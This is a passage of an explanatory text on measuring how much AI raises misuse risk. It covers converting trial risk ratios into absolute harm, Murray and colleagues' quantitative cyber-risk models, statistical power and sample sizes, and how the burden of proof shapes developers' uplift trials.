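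Decisions should be based on absolute terms, but a trial seldom supplies the absolute figure that a decision needs. Volunteers who succeed 5% of the time in a laboratory stocked for them might succeed once in 10,000 attempts if they also had to find materials and avoid the police. Multiplying that lower rate by the trial's risk ratio of 3.4 gives 0.034%, which is a more sensible guess at their success rate with AI than the absurd 12.01% produced by adding the trial's 12 percentage points. Doctors do much the same when they apply a drug's relative effect from a trial to a patient's own level of risk.

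The ratio may not carry over either, because the real project has steps that the trial left out. Still, an evaluator can use the trial's ratio to estimate the real-world uplift, and then report that estimate as a difference.

### From success rates to expected harm

Added harm is the number of attempts × the change in the probability of success × the harm from each success. With 1,000 attempts, a rise from 5% to 17% adds 120 successes, or one for about every eight people who have the AI. A rise from 0.01% to 0.034% adds 0.24 successes, or one for about every 4,200 people.

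Whether an extra quarter of a success is negligible depends on how much harm each success does. If each success were a scam costing $1,000, the 120 extra successes would cost $120,000. If each success killed a million people, the 0.24 extra successes would amount to 240,000 more expected deaths, and the chance of at least one such disaster in 1,000 attempts would rise from about 10% to 29%.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this kind of calculation to nine types of cyber-attack. For each type, they first estimated four quantities in a world with little or no AI: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They based these estimates on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. Then they estimated how each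 quantity would change if attackers had AI that reached given scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Finally, they ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges to produce a range for the total annual damage.

According to the models, the AI of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine types. No single quantity explained most of the increase, so a trial that measures only success could miss much of it. If AI raised all four quantities by 20%, expected damage would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), but the trial would show only that success was 1.2 times as likely.

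Nearly all the estimates of AI's effect are based on judgement. For one type of attack, nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the other types, Murray and colleagues used language models acting as experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the probabilities of success. The language models tended to predict less added risk than the humans, with less uncertainty, and the gap in predicted risk was larger for more capable AI.

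Errors in the estimates also compound. If each of the four estimates could independently be off by a factor of two in either direction, their product could be off by a factor of about four. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and publish them so that experts can see where they disagree. This is useful because two people who disagree about whether an AI system is dangerous may find that they agree about its effect on success and disagree only about the number of attackers.

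*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly argues that risk estimates in general should inform decisions but not determine them. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them, so neither has all the information an estimate needs. A company that must stay below a risk limit also has a reason to choose low estimates. Regulators could reduce that incentive by having separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack. Even then, the paper would use risk estimates mainly to help set thresholds for capabilities, which are easier to test.

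### Finding no effect and ruling one out

A trial may find no statistically significant uplift simply because it was too small. A trial's power is the chance that it will find a significant effect when an effect of a given size exists. At the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 435 people per group to have 80% power to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. With 55 per group, as in the median study that Paskov and colleagues examined, the power is about 17%, so about five out of six such trials would miss the effect even if AI had doubled the number of people capable of something dangerous.

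The number of people a trial needs depends on the success rates with and without AI. About 105 people per group are enough to detect a rise from 5% to 17%, but a rise from 50% to 62% takes nearly 270, because results vary more by chance when success is about as likely as failure. Detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.034% would take about 60,000 per group. Nobody will run a trial that large, so evaluators have to test easier tasks and estimate the uplift on harder ones.

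To rule out an uplift, researchers need a confidence interval that excludes every effect large enough to matter. Hong and colleagues ran a superiority trial, which is designed to detect a benefit. The confidence interval for its risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which excludes a fivefold gain but not a doubling. The upper limit is also just below the 2.8× that Anthropic called acceptable for Opus 4, although that threshold concerned a different task. Whether the trial is reassuring therefore depends on how large an effect would be worrying, which researchers should ideally decide before seeing the result.

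Ruling out a gain of 5 points also takes a large trial. If the true success rate is 5% both with and without AI, researchers need about 300 people per group for an 80% chance that the upper end of the interval will fall below 5 points. Small groups leave much larger gains possible. None of the 12 people with Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol, but even if 22% of such people could, a group of 12 would have no successes about 5% of the time.

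The consequences of an uplift result depend on whether the developer has to show that a model is dangerous or rule the danger out. In a separate trial, Anthropic gave 20 biologists with PhDs up to 20 hours to propose new biological workflows. It decided in advance that a notable result would require a significant difference between people with and without AI, and at least some participants who fully succeeded. Those with AI scored about twice as high, but the result did not meet this standard because graders did not broadly judge any single plan likely to succeed. With Opus 4, by contrast, Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards because it could not rule the danger out.

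A company that is required to act only if danger is proven can avoid acting by running small trials, which seldom prove anything. If it must instead keep safeguards in place until it shows that the danger is absent, a small trial will seldom let it remove them, so it has a reason to pay for a larger one.
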